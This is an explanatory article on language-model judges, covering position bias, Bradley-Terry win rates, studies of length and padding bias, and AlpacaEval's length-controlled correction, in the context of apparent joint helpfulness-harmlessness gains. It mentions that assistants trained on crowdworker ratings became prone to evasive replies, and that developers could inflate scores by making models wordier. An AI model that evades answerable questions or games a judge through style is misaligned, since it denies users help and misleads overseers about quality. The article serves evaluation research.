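# How language-model judges score verbose, hedged and caveat-laden answers

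## How a model judge compares two answers

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that someone prompts to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers adopted this method because paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive, and because most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key that a simple program could use. Developers now use judges for more than ranking chatbots. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe their use throughout safety work, to label training data, run safety benchmarks, probe models for weaknesses and screen live conversations.

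### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives the user's question, one or two answers, and instructions. It returns a score or a choice, often with a short explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for both tasks. The prompt for comparing two answers tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then choose A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge not to let length influence the verdict, which is slightly at odds with considering depth and level of detail, since longer answers tend to have more of both. The prompt for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10 lists the same six factors but doesn't mention length.

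Researchers ask the judge a different question when they want to compare safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked their judges which of two outputs was safer, allowed "Tie" as a third option, and wanted no explanation. Their prompt included two worked examples, one of which pairs an answer with a wordier paraphrase of itself and gives "Tie" as the correct verdict. The judges therefore had a hint that extra words alone do not make an answer safer.

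Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. With 50 models, each question needs 50 separate scores, while comparing every pair takes 1,225 comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues note that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

One weakness of comparing answers directly is that it brings out differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers, noted which one a judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering tone without changing its facts. When they asked the judge again, its verdict flipped in about 35% of cases if it compared the two answers directly and in about 9% if it scored each one separately. They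 also gave judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well and so should have tied. Judges gave these pairs equal scores in 85 to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, when scoring the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% when comparing them directly.

Single scores may be steadier partly because the scale is coarse. Two answers that both get a 6 out of 7 tie, even if a direct comparison would have shown a slight preference for one. The judges were also open models from the Llama and Qwen families, so the 35% figure may not hold for other models.

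### Why judges see the answers in both orders

Model judges often change their verdict when the order of two answers is swapped. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan and judged the first more detailed. After a swap, it again judged the first more detailed, although that was now the other list. Zheng and colleagues also ran a wider test, using the same model to generate two similar answers to each question. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent after a swap 65% of the time, GPT-3.5's 46% and Claude-v1's 24%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either, but the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first.

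Newer models still give inconsistent verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports them on 25% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and on 76% for the older Llama3-8B. Position preference also varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which includes tests on judgments of text summaries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 strongly favoured the second position, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference.

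The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and call anything else a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant average the two results. Another option, which needs only one judgment per pair, is to pick the order at random and let the errors cancel over many questions. Each of these methods keeps position bias from being mistaken for a preference about style, but none recovers the information lost to it. If a judge always chose the second answer, for example, averaging would make it look completely indifferent to length.

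Scoring each answer on its own does not remove all order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour scores at particular positions in the list of options, and that the order of the criteria also affects the scores.

### From verdicts to a win rate

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer to another model's. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 50% if ties are included in the total and 62.5% if they are excluded, so two published win rates may not be comparable.

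To rank many models at once, researchers turn win rates into strengths. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use it to rank chatbots from the votes of people who visit their website and compare two anonymous answers. It gives each model a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

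P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of a − b, which turns any difference in strength into a probability between 0 and 1. If the strengths are equal, e^0 is 1 and the probability is one half. If A's strength is 0.4 higher than B's, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67 and 1 / 1.67 is about 0.60, so A should win about 60% of the time. Adding 5 to every model's strength would not change any prediction, because only the differences matter.

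In practice, researchers work backwards from the verdicts to find the strengths that make those verdicts most probable. With two models and no ties, the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a 60% win rate gives ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. Some leaderboards instead use the Elo scale from chess, on which the same difference is about 70 points.

The model assumes that strengths add up. If A is 0.4 ahead of B and B is 0.4 ahead of C, A must be 0.8 ahead of C and should win about 69% of the time. But Tripathi and colleagues found that when a Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C in roughly 8 to 11% of cases. That error is tolerable for a ranking, but strengths are calculated from the judge's verdicts, so anything that sways the verdicts also affects the strengths. If a change of style alone lifts a model's win rate from 50% to 60%,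 its measured strength rises by 0.4, just as it would if its answers had improved.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and joint gains

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the user's request, and harmlessness is how well it avoids causing or enabling harm. Safety training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) intended to make the model's answers less harmful. A joint gain is an increase in both helpfulness and harmlessness that developers report after training.

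A joint gain is notable because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities separately. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Scoring models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds of feedback worked better and produced assistants that were very helpful and much less harmful, an early joint gain with people as the judges.

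*Constitutional AI* (2022) notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. It adds that crowdworkers in earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which made the assistant prone to evasion. Human raters, like model judges, can therefore reward the way an answer is given.

### One question, five answers

Complaints about chatbot prose often treat "long", "hedged" and "cautious" as the same thing. The plain answer and four variants below all respond to one harmless question: what is the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day? The NHS, Britain's health service, sets the limit in *Paracetamol for adults* at eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. The FDA, the American drug regulator, sets the same 4,000 mg limit for the drug, which Americans call acetaminophen.

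| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, and leave at least four hours between doses. |
| Longer, same content | The most an adult should take in any period of 24 hours is eight tablets, where each tablet contains 500 mg of the drug. Between one dose and the next, it is necessary to wait, and the length of that wait should be at least four hours. |
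| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think you should take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, and perhaps leave at least four hours between doses. |
| With a caveat | Take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, and leave at least four hours between doses. Ask a pharmacist or doctor first if you weigh less than 50 kg or have a liver or kidney condition, and avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol. |
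| Opening with an apology | I'm sorry, I cannot respond to this. Take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, and leave at least four hours between doses. |

The longer version has 47 words, compared with 19 in the shorter one, and adds no information. A judge that chooses it has a length preference, meaning it favours longer answers more than their content warrants.

The version with a caveat also has 47 words, but its extra words add information. A caveat is a warning, disclaimer or piece of advice to consult a professional, added to an answer that still helps. The NHS page has the same warnings, and for a reader with liver disease they matter more than the rest of the answer. A judge that prefers this version may be right. If an experiment compares it only with the plain answer, a preference for it could come from the extra length or the added information. Comparing it with the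 longer version, which has the same number of words, would separate the two effects.

A hedge expresses uncertainty about a claim, and the hedged answer gives the same limit with less confidence. Whether that makes it worse depends on how reliable the answering model is on such questions, which the judge cannot tell from the answer. The hedge is misleading and unhelpful if the model usually gets doses right, but an honest warning if it often gets them wrong.

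The apology differs from the other items in the table. Here, an apology means a refusal-style opening, whether or not a refusal follows. In the table none follows, so the answer contradicts itself and is slightly worse than the plain one. Adding the same opening to dangerous instructions leaves them just as dangerous, but the text now begins the way safe answers often do.

A judge could reward one of these four features and punish another, so evidence about apologies is weak evidence about hedges. A finding about "cautious style" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four the experimenters changed.

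### Two meanings of bias

Researchers call a judge biased in two situations. In the first, the verdict changes when only the wording changes. Tripathi and colleagues let R(y) be the judge's verdict on an answer y, and let y′ be the same answer with an added feature that is irrelevant to the criterion. The judge is biased if R(y) ≠ R(y′). This test doesn't require a human rater, but someone has to decide that the feature is irrelevant, which is easy for padding and harder for a caveat.

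In the second situation, the judge differs from human raters. Judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. But human ratings are an inconsistent standard. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that much of the field has adopted human ratings as a standard without checking what those ratings measure.

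A judge can have one of these biases without the other. If human raters like long answers, a judge that copies them faithfully has no bias in the second sense but plenty in the first. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give a safety example. If 80% of the answers that people marked as safe contained an apology, a judge could agree with people most of the time by detecting apologies, without assessing safety. Conversely, the model Command R Plus agreed with human annotators on just 62% of comparisons in their study, joint lowest of eleven judges, yet it was close to perfect at recognising when a superficial change had made an answer no safer.

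### The claim under test

Model judges reportedly favour long answers full of hedges, disclaimers and safety caveats, scoring them higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If so, safety training can seem to improve both qualities at once when it has mainly changed the style of the answers.

A test of the claim could start with matched pairs like those in the table. For the claim to hold, judges must prefer the wordier or more cautious version in both orders when the content is the same, whether they are asked which answer is more helpful or which is safer. A preference on only one of these questions could not produce a joint gain. Safety training must also push models towards the favoured style, because otherwise the preference would not raise their scores. The gain should also shrink once researchers control for style, and there should be no matching improvement in tests that do not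 depend on a judge's preferences, such as a direct count of how often the model gives dangerous instructions.

Suppose a safety-trained model beats its predecessor 60% of the time on both counts, which is a gap of 0.4 in the logistic model. Suppose also that the predecessor's answers, rewritten in the new style with the same content, beat the originals 57% of the time, a gap of about 0.28. If the effects are additive, style accounts for most of the gain, and the remaining 0.12 corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. If the rewritten answers beat the originals only half the time, style explains none of the gain, and the claim fails for that model and that judge.

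## Tests of whether judges prefer longer answers

A fair test of length preference needs two answers that differ only in length. Such pairs are hard to make because extra words usually add a detail, an example or a clearer explanation. Words that add nothing make an answer more tedious to read, which is a reasonable ground for marking it down. Researchers have padded answers artificially, compared answers that happened to differ in length, and compared judges' verdicts with people's. Nearly all of them asked which answer was better in general, so their results don't establish how length affects verdicts when the question is about safety.

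### A list that repeats itself

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test on answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. They picked 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and pasted the rephrased items in front of the originals. A list of five tips became a list of ten, with each tip stated twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

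Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly declared a tie when they compared an answer with an exact copy of itself.

This test separates length from content about as well as any, but the padding is crude. A judge can penalize a repetitive list and still prefer ordinary wordiness, so GPT-4's result mostly shows that it detected the duplicates. The sample is also small. GPT-4 failed in 2 of 23 cases, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%.

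### GPT-4 and human raters

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) used more natural material. They had one small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of these answers in both orders, and counted inconsistent verdicts as draws. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large.

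This test can't separate the effect of length from that of content. A longer travel post has room for more beaches and museums, and Saito and colleagues warn that the longer answers may really have been better. They chose creative prompts partly because answers to other kinds of question varied too little in length, so the result may not apply to factual questions. The strength of the preference also differed between the three prompts, so they doubt that anyone could correct for length afterwards without knowing the pattern for each prompt. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 favoured shorter summaries, mainly when it scored them one at a time, so the preference may reverse for summaries.

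Their second experiment used human raters as the standard. They took pairs of conversations from the data that Bai and colleagues had collected, in which a crowdworker had already marked the better one, and asked GPT-4 which assistant was more helpful. GPT-4 usually agreed with the rater when the rater had chosen the longer answer, and much less often when the rater had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measure the difference as

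bias = P(judge disagrees | rater chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | rater chose the longer)

GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters 32.8 percentage points more often when they had preferred the shorter answer than when they had preferred the longer one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 42.8 points. The raters also tended to prefer longer answers, and Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a cruder version of this preference from similar data.

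A judge with no preference for length can also get a positive value. Suppose that longer answers really are better in 70% of pairs, and that raters pick the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random. The raters would then be wrong half the time when they chose the shorter answer, but only about 16% of the time when they chose the longer one. A perfect judge would disagree with them at exactly those rates and score about 0.34, slightly more than GPT-4 did. These percentages are invented, but noise on that scale is believable, given how often Bai and colleagues' researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers. The experiment shows that GPT-4 departed from the raters mostly in one direction, but it can't show how much of that was GPT-4's error.

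### Length or information

Perhaps judges like what the extra words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make this case. They treat the quality of an answer z to a question x, as a judge perceives it, as the sum of two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. H is information mass, which Hu and colleagues measure as conditional entropy, roughly how much of an answer could not be predicted from the question. The textbook formula for conditional entropy is −Σ p(x, z) log p(z|x), and they compute a version defined on matrices. New points add to an answer's entropy as well as its length, but repetition adds hardly any entropy. In their data, entropy rose steadily with word count, so on this account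 length raises the win rate mainly by bringing in information.

Hu and colleagues tested how answer length affects a judge's preferences on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. GPT-4 served as both the judge and the reference. When they tripled the length of each GPT-4 answer by repeating its text, which added no information, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated remarks did much worse than the originals, even though their entropy was kept at a similar level. But asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its win rate to about 66%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 16%.

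The pasting result is good evidence against the idea that judges simply reward length. But the test has the same weakness as the doubled list, since three copies of an answer are visibly defective. The equation is also hard to refute. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept the answer, so any drop in win rate that entropy doesn't explain can count as a drop in desirability. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the information is wanted. In one of their examples, a question about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a short one.

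They address this by comparing answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. They then compare a model's 350-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words, and a 700-word answer with a reference of 600 to 800 words. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three prompts, as judged by GPT-4 and by human raters. The "enhanced" prompt asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

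| Prompt | Usual reference, GPT-4 judge | Usual reference, people | Matched length, GPT-4 judge | Matched length, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Matching answer lengths shrank the advantage of detailed answers from about 16 points above an even split to about 5, and brought the judge to within about a point of the human raters in every row. In the two left-hand columns, the gap between detailed and concise answers was about 50 points for GPT-4 and about 51 for people, so GPT-4 did not favor detail more strongly than people did.

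Hu and colleagues also used matched lengths to re-examine direct preference optimisation, a common training method that adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made the answers of three Tülu 2 models 39 to 45% longer. The largest model's win rate against the usual reference rose by 8.3 points, or 7.0 points at matched length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Matching lengths therefore removed between a sixth and a third of the apparent improvement.

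Matching requires good reference answers at every length, but a question with a one-line answer may have no good 700-word version. A bland 700-word reference would make any model that rambled look better than it is. The more widely used alternative keeps the original comparisons and then uses regression to estimate the effect of length.

### Two audits that disagree

In 2026 two audits of newer judges reached what look like opposite conclusions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 50 pairs in which a language model had tried to expand a short answer without adding facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, and the score is

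b = P(prefers the longer answer) − P(prefers the shorter answer)

The length-preference score runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no preference. Three judges clearly favoured longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, covered 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. They used the answer pairs of MT-Bench, which different chatbots had written and people had already compared. Their measure is the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the verdict:

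r = cov(L, V) / (σ_L σ_V), where L = length of A − length of B and V is the verdict

This measure also runs from −1 to 1. All 21 values were below 0.011, and 18 were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues infer that length has become a much smaller practical concern over two generations of models, but they warn against extending this conclusion beyond the single prompt and measure they used.

All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, so the results can be shown side by side. The middle column gives results for judges prompted to analyse the answers step by step before choosing.

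| Judge | b, minimal prompt (Soumik) | b, step-by-step prompt (Soumik) | r on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 0.004 |

The difference in formula explains only a little of this. If every pair had the same gap in length, the longer answer came first half the time and the judge never declared a tie, r and b would be equal, so a b of 0.44 would give an r of 0.44. If the gaps instead followed a bell curve, the same b would give an r of about 0.35. Both values of r are far from 0.001.

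The choice of pairs probably matters more. Soumik's two answers are meant to be equally good, so a judge has little except length to choose by. On MT-Bench one answer is often plainly better, and a weak preference for length will rarely change the verdict. If the longer answer were better about half the time, the correlation could be close to zero even for a judge that breaks ties by length.

Norman and colleagues found a correlation of almost exactly zero between length and verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. For unbiased judges to produce that result, length and quality would have to be almost unrelated, which is hard to believe. Human raters preferred longer answers in the data that Saito and colleagues used, and more detailed ones in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If the same is true on MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with people should show a positive correlation even if it has no length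 bias. The calculation itself may explain the near-zero values. Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders but don't explain how they combined the results. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of L, the difference in length. If the verdict is recorded by which answer won, rather than by its position, a longer answer that wins in both orders adds one positive and one negative result, which cancel out. Any judge with consistent verdicts would then come out near zero, whether or not it favored longer answers.

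The correlations are also smaller than chance alone would usually produce. With 2,391 pairs and no real relationship, a correlation would typically be about 0.02 away from zero, twice the largest value reported. The 21 values are not independent, because the judges all compared the same pairs, and their small size doesn't prove a mistake. But it would be unwise to treat them as evidence that judges no longer prefer longer answers.

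In 16 of the 50 pairs in Soumik's test, the attempt at expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik sensibly scored these pairs by actual length, but a preference for the longer answer in them doesn't show a preference for padding. The sample is also small. Claude's −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be luck unless Claude declared ties on most pairs. The values for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss as luck.

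A second set of 25 pairs compared a full answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the full answer in 88 to 100% of cases. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also pass this test, so the result reveals little about Llama and the Gemini models. It is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which recognised useful length without rewarding the padding.

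Formatting had a larger effect than length in the same audit. When Soumik gave the judges the same content both as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same scale. Longer answers often contain more formatting, so it can be easy to confuse the two preferences when comparing natural answers.

### Padding the worse answer, and then the better one

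Another kind of test starts with a pair in which one answer is known to be better and checks whether padding the worse one can change the judge's verdict. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs that people had compared. For the length test, a language model rewrote each pair to make the worse answer longer and the better one shorter, while keeping the substance as far as possible. The score, measured on 291 pairs, is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

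GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 66% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 31%, DeepSeek-R1 23%, Kimi-K2 13% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11%. Four models fine-tuned specifically for judging lost between 24% and 74%, so specialised training did not prevent the losses. The newer general models did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they are still not very good judges if they lose a tenth to a third of their correct verdicts.

Some of these reversals may not be due to length. Shortening the better answer may have removed something useful, and judges' verdicts sometimes change for no reason. To address the first problem, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check every rewritten pair and dropped those in which it no longer preferred the better answer. The model was a questionable choice for this check because it scored +0.40 in Soumik's audit. If length swayed Gemini on some pairs, the check removed the pairs most likely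 to expose the problem in other judges, and the percentages above are too low.

The design can catch a judge that likes padding, but not one that dislikes it. Because only the worse answer is padded, a judge that dislikes padding will easily pick the better one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, avoided this by padding each answer in turn. They used 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers that were both meant to be correct, one clearer and more coherent than the other. To separate the effect of padding from chance, they also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after padding. They call the difference a bias only if it is reliably above 5% of verdicts.

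GPT-3.5 Turbo again favored padded answers. With all five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, padding the better answer turned enough verdicts against it to count as a bias. Lukassen and colleagues were mainly interested in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed choice without writing any text. Only three of the eight they tested had this bias against padding. They also cite earlier work on one of these models, Jev, which did not prefer the longer of two answers but lost 8.8 points of accuracy when the rejected answer was more elaborately written.

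Judges may be right to penalize padding. The better answers in this set were better because they were clear and coherent, and padding makes an answer less clear, so with enough padding the other answer may deserve to win. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check the padded pairs, so their figures can't show whether the judges overreacted or judged fairly. Either way, the results count against the idea that current judges simply reward extra words. They are also consistent with Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for shorter answers in Soumik's audit, though that was weak evidence on its own.

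The judges of 2026 may still favour longer answers when the extra words add something, as people do. All of this padding came from a model instructed to add no information, whereas the extra sentences from safety-trained models are more likely to be warnings and qualifications, which at least look like content.

### Whether reasoning helps

A judge that reasons before choosing might be less likely to favor longer answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* using Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before the verdict or skip it. They used pairs in which one answer was verifiably better and had another model make the worse answer wordier. The judge scored 83.5 out of 100 with reasoning and 73.9 without it.

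However, reasoning improved this judge's accuracy in general. On the harder chat questions in the same benchmark, its accuracy without any padding rose from 60% to 79%. The improvement on padded pairs may therefore come from finding the right answer more often, with no change in how length affects its scoring. Jayarao and colleagues also padded only the worse answer, so their test can't detect whether the judge penalizes padding.

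In Soumik's tests, by contrast, asking for step-by-step analysis moved GPT-4o's length preference from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. The preference did not fall in either Gemini model or in Llama. In JudgeBiasBench, length swayed more verdicts from the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 than from Kimi-K2, which is not a reasoning model.

These findings may be compatible. When one answer contains a mistake, a judge that reasons carefully can find it, and length then matters less. But a judge that has to write an analysis of two equally good answers may list the extra details in the longer one as advantages. The step-by-step prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench from 58% to 65%. A judge can evidently agree more with people while also favoring longer answers more, as one would expect if people like longer answers too.

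### Telling the judge to ignore length

Zheng and colleagues' comparison prompt told judges not to let length influence their evaluation, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 still preferred the answer with the doubled list nine times out of ten. Saito and colleagues' prompt opens with the same wording and asks for the verdict in the same format, so GPT-4 probably had the instruction in their test too.

In more recent tests, Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore length, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding and the 2026 judges penalized it, so neither followed the instruction literally. The same prompt told the judges to ignore the order of the answers. The 2026 language models almost entirely did, but all eight typed decision models changed a noticeable share of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. Whether a judge follows this kind of instruction seems to depend on the judge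 and on the feature it is told to ignore.

Training a judge may have more effect than instructing it, but it can overcorrect in the same way. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs in which the worse answer had some misleading feature, such as extra length, a fake citation or a confident tone. Across all twelve features, the share of its correct verdicts that it lost to them fell from 27% to 11%. But its accuracy on the doctored pairs rose to 77%, above its 72% on the untouched ones. A judge that had learned to ignore the features should do about equally well on both, so this one had apparently learned to penalize them. That would help it on this benchmark but hurt it whenever the better answer was long.

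None of these studies ran the same judge on the same pairs with and without the instruction to ignore length, so the instruction's effect is unknown. It may do nothing, or it may partly explain why newer judges give padded answers lower scores. In Soumik's audit, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for padded answers under a minimal prompt that asked only for a verdict and reasons, so at least some judges don't need the instruction to avoid favoring padding.

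## AlpacaEval and its correction for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known regression of this kind. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the comparison model's. Many papers on training chatbots now report this corrected win rate as their main result, so any weakness in it affects those papers' claims.

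### How AlpacaEval scores a model

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. The model under test answers each instruction, and a judge compares its answer with one from a fixed comparison model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo named gpt-4-1106-preview. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, written as a percentage, so a model that the judge rates as equal to GPT-4 Turbo gets 50%.

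The random order deals with position bias. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length or style at first, because human raters in their data had similar preferences. That was defensible while AlpacaEval was used to check progress during model development. Once it became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier, probably by more than they could have with human raters.

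Dubois and colleagues measured how much verbosity affected win rates by adding one sentence to each tested model's prompt. The sentence asked either for as much detail as possible or for an answer as concise as possible that still gave all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for detail. Weaker models also gained. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, slightly below GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, but asking for detail raised its score to 24.4%, well above the older GPT-4's.

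### The regression

The correction starts from a formula that predicts the judge's verdict on a single pair of answers:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here m is the tested model, b is the comparison model and x is the instruction. With only the first term, this would be the Bradley-Terry model.

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage, whatever the instruction and whatever the length of its answer.

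The second term is the effect of length. L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, so the fraction measures how unusual that difference is. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. It is nearly linear near zero and flattens further away, which builds in the assumption that the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ sets the size of the effect, and Dubois and colleagues estimate it separately for each model.

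The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the comparison model. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be much better at coding than at anything else. The number γ_x describes the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly the tested model's results depend on it. The term is there to account for variation that would otherwise make the other two terms less precise, not to remove a bias.

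Dubois and colleagues first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the 805 values of γ_x. They then fit a separate regression for each model, choosing the three remaining numbers (its general advantage, its length coefficient and its sensitivity to difficulty) that best predict the judge's verdicts on its answers. A penalty on large coefficients guards against overfitting. Because each model has its own regression, adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the old scores unchanged.

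To get the corrected win rate, they set L_m equal to L_b. The fraction is then zero, tanh(0) is zero, and the whole length term disappears:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The length-corrected score still behaves like a win rate. It lies between 0 and 100%, the comparison model gets exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

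In an invented example with a single instruction, suppose the model term is −0.3, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the third term is zero. The tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. The total is 0.31, which the logistic function converts to a 57.7% chance of winning. Removing the length term leaves −0.3, which gives 42.6%, so the correction moves the model from ahead of its rival to behind it. If the answer had been two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would have been 61.6%, only about four points higher than with one.

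### Effects on the leaderboard

The table gives the results for all six models that Dubois and colleagues prompted for shorter or longer answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
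| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

The range shrank from 41 points to about 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly vanished for Mixtral. The correction was less effective for the other four models. GPT-4-0613 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, compared with 14 before the correction, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly. This is partly because the correction raised these four models' low scores, and the same change in log-odds moves a score by more points when it is nearer to 50%. Measured in log-odds, the advantage of detail fell by about 80% for GPT-4 Turbo but only by about 40% for GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining advantage may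 be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

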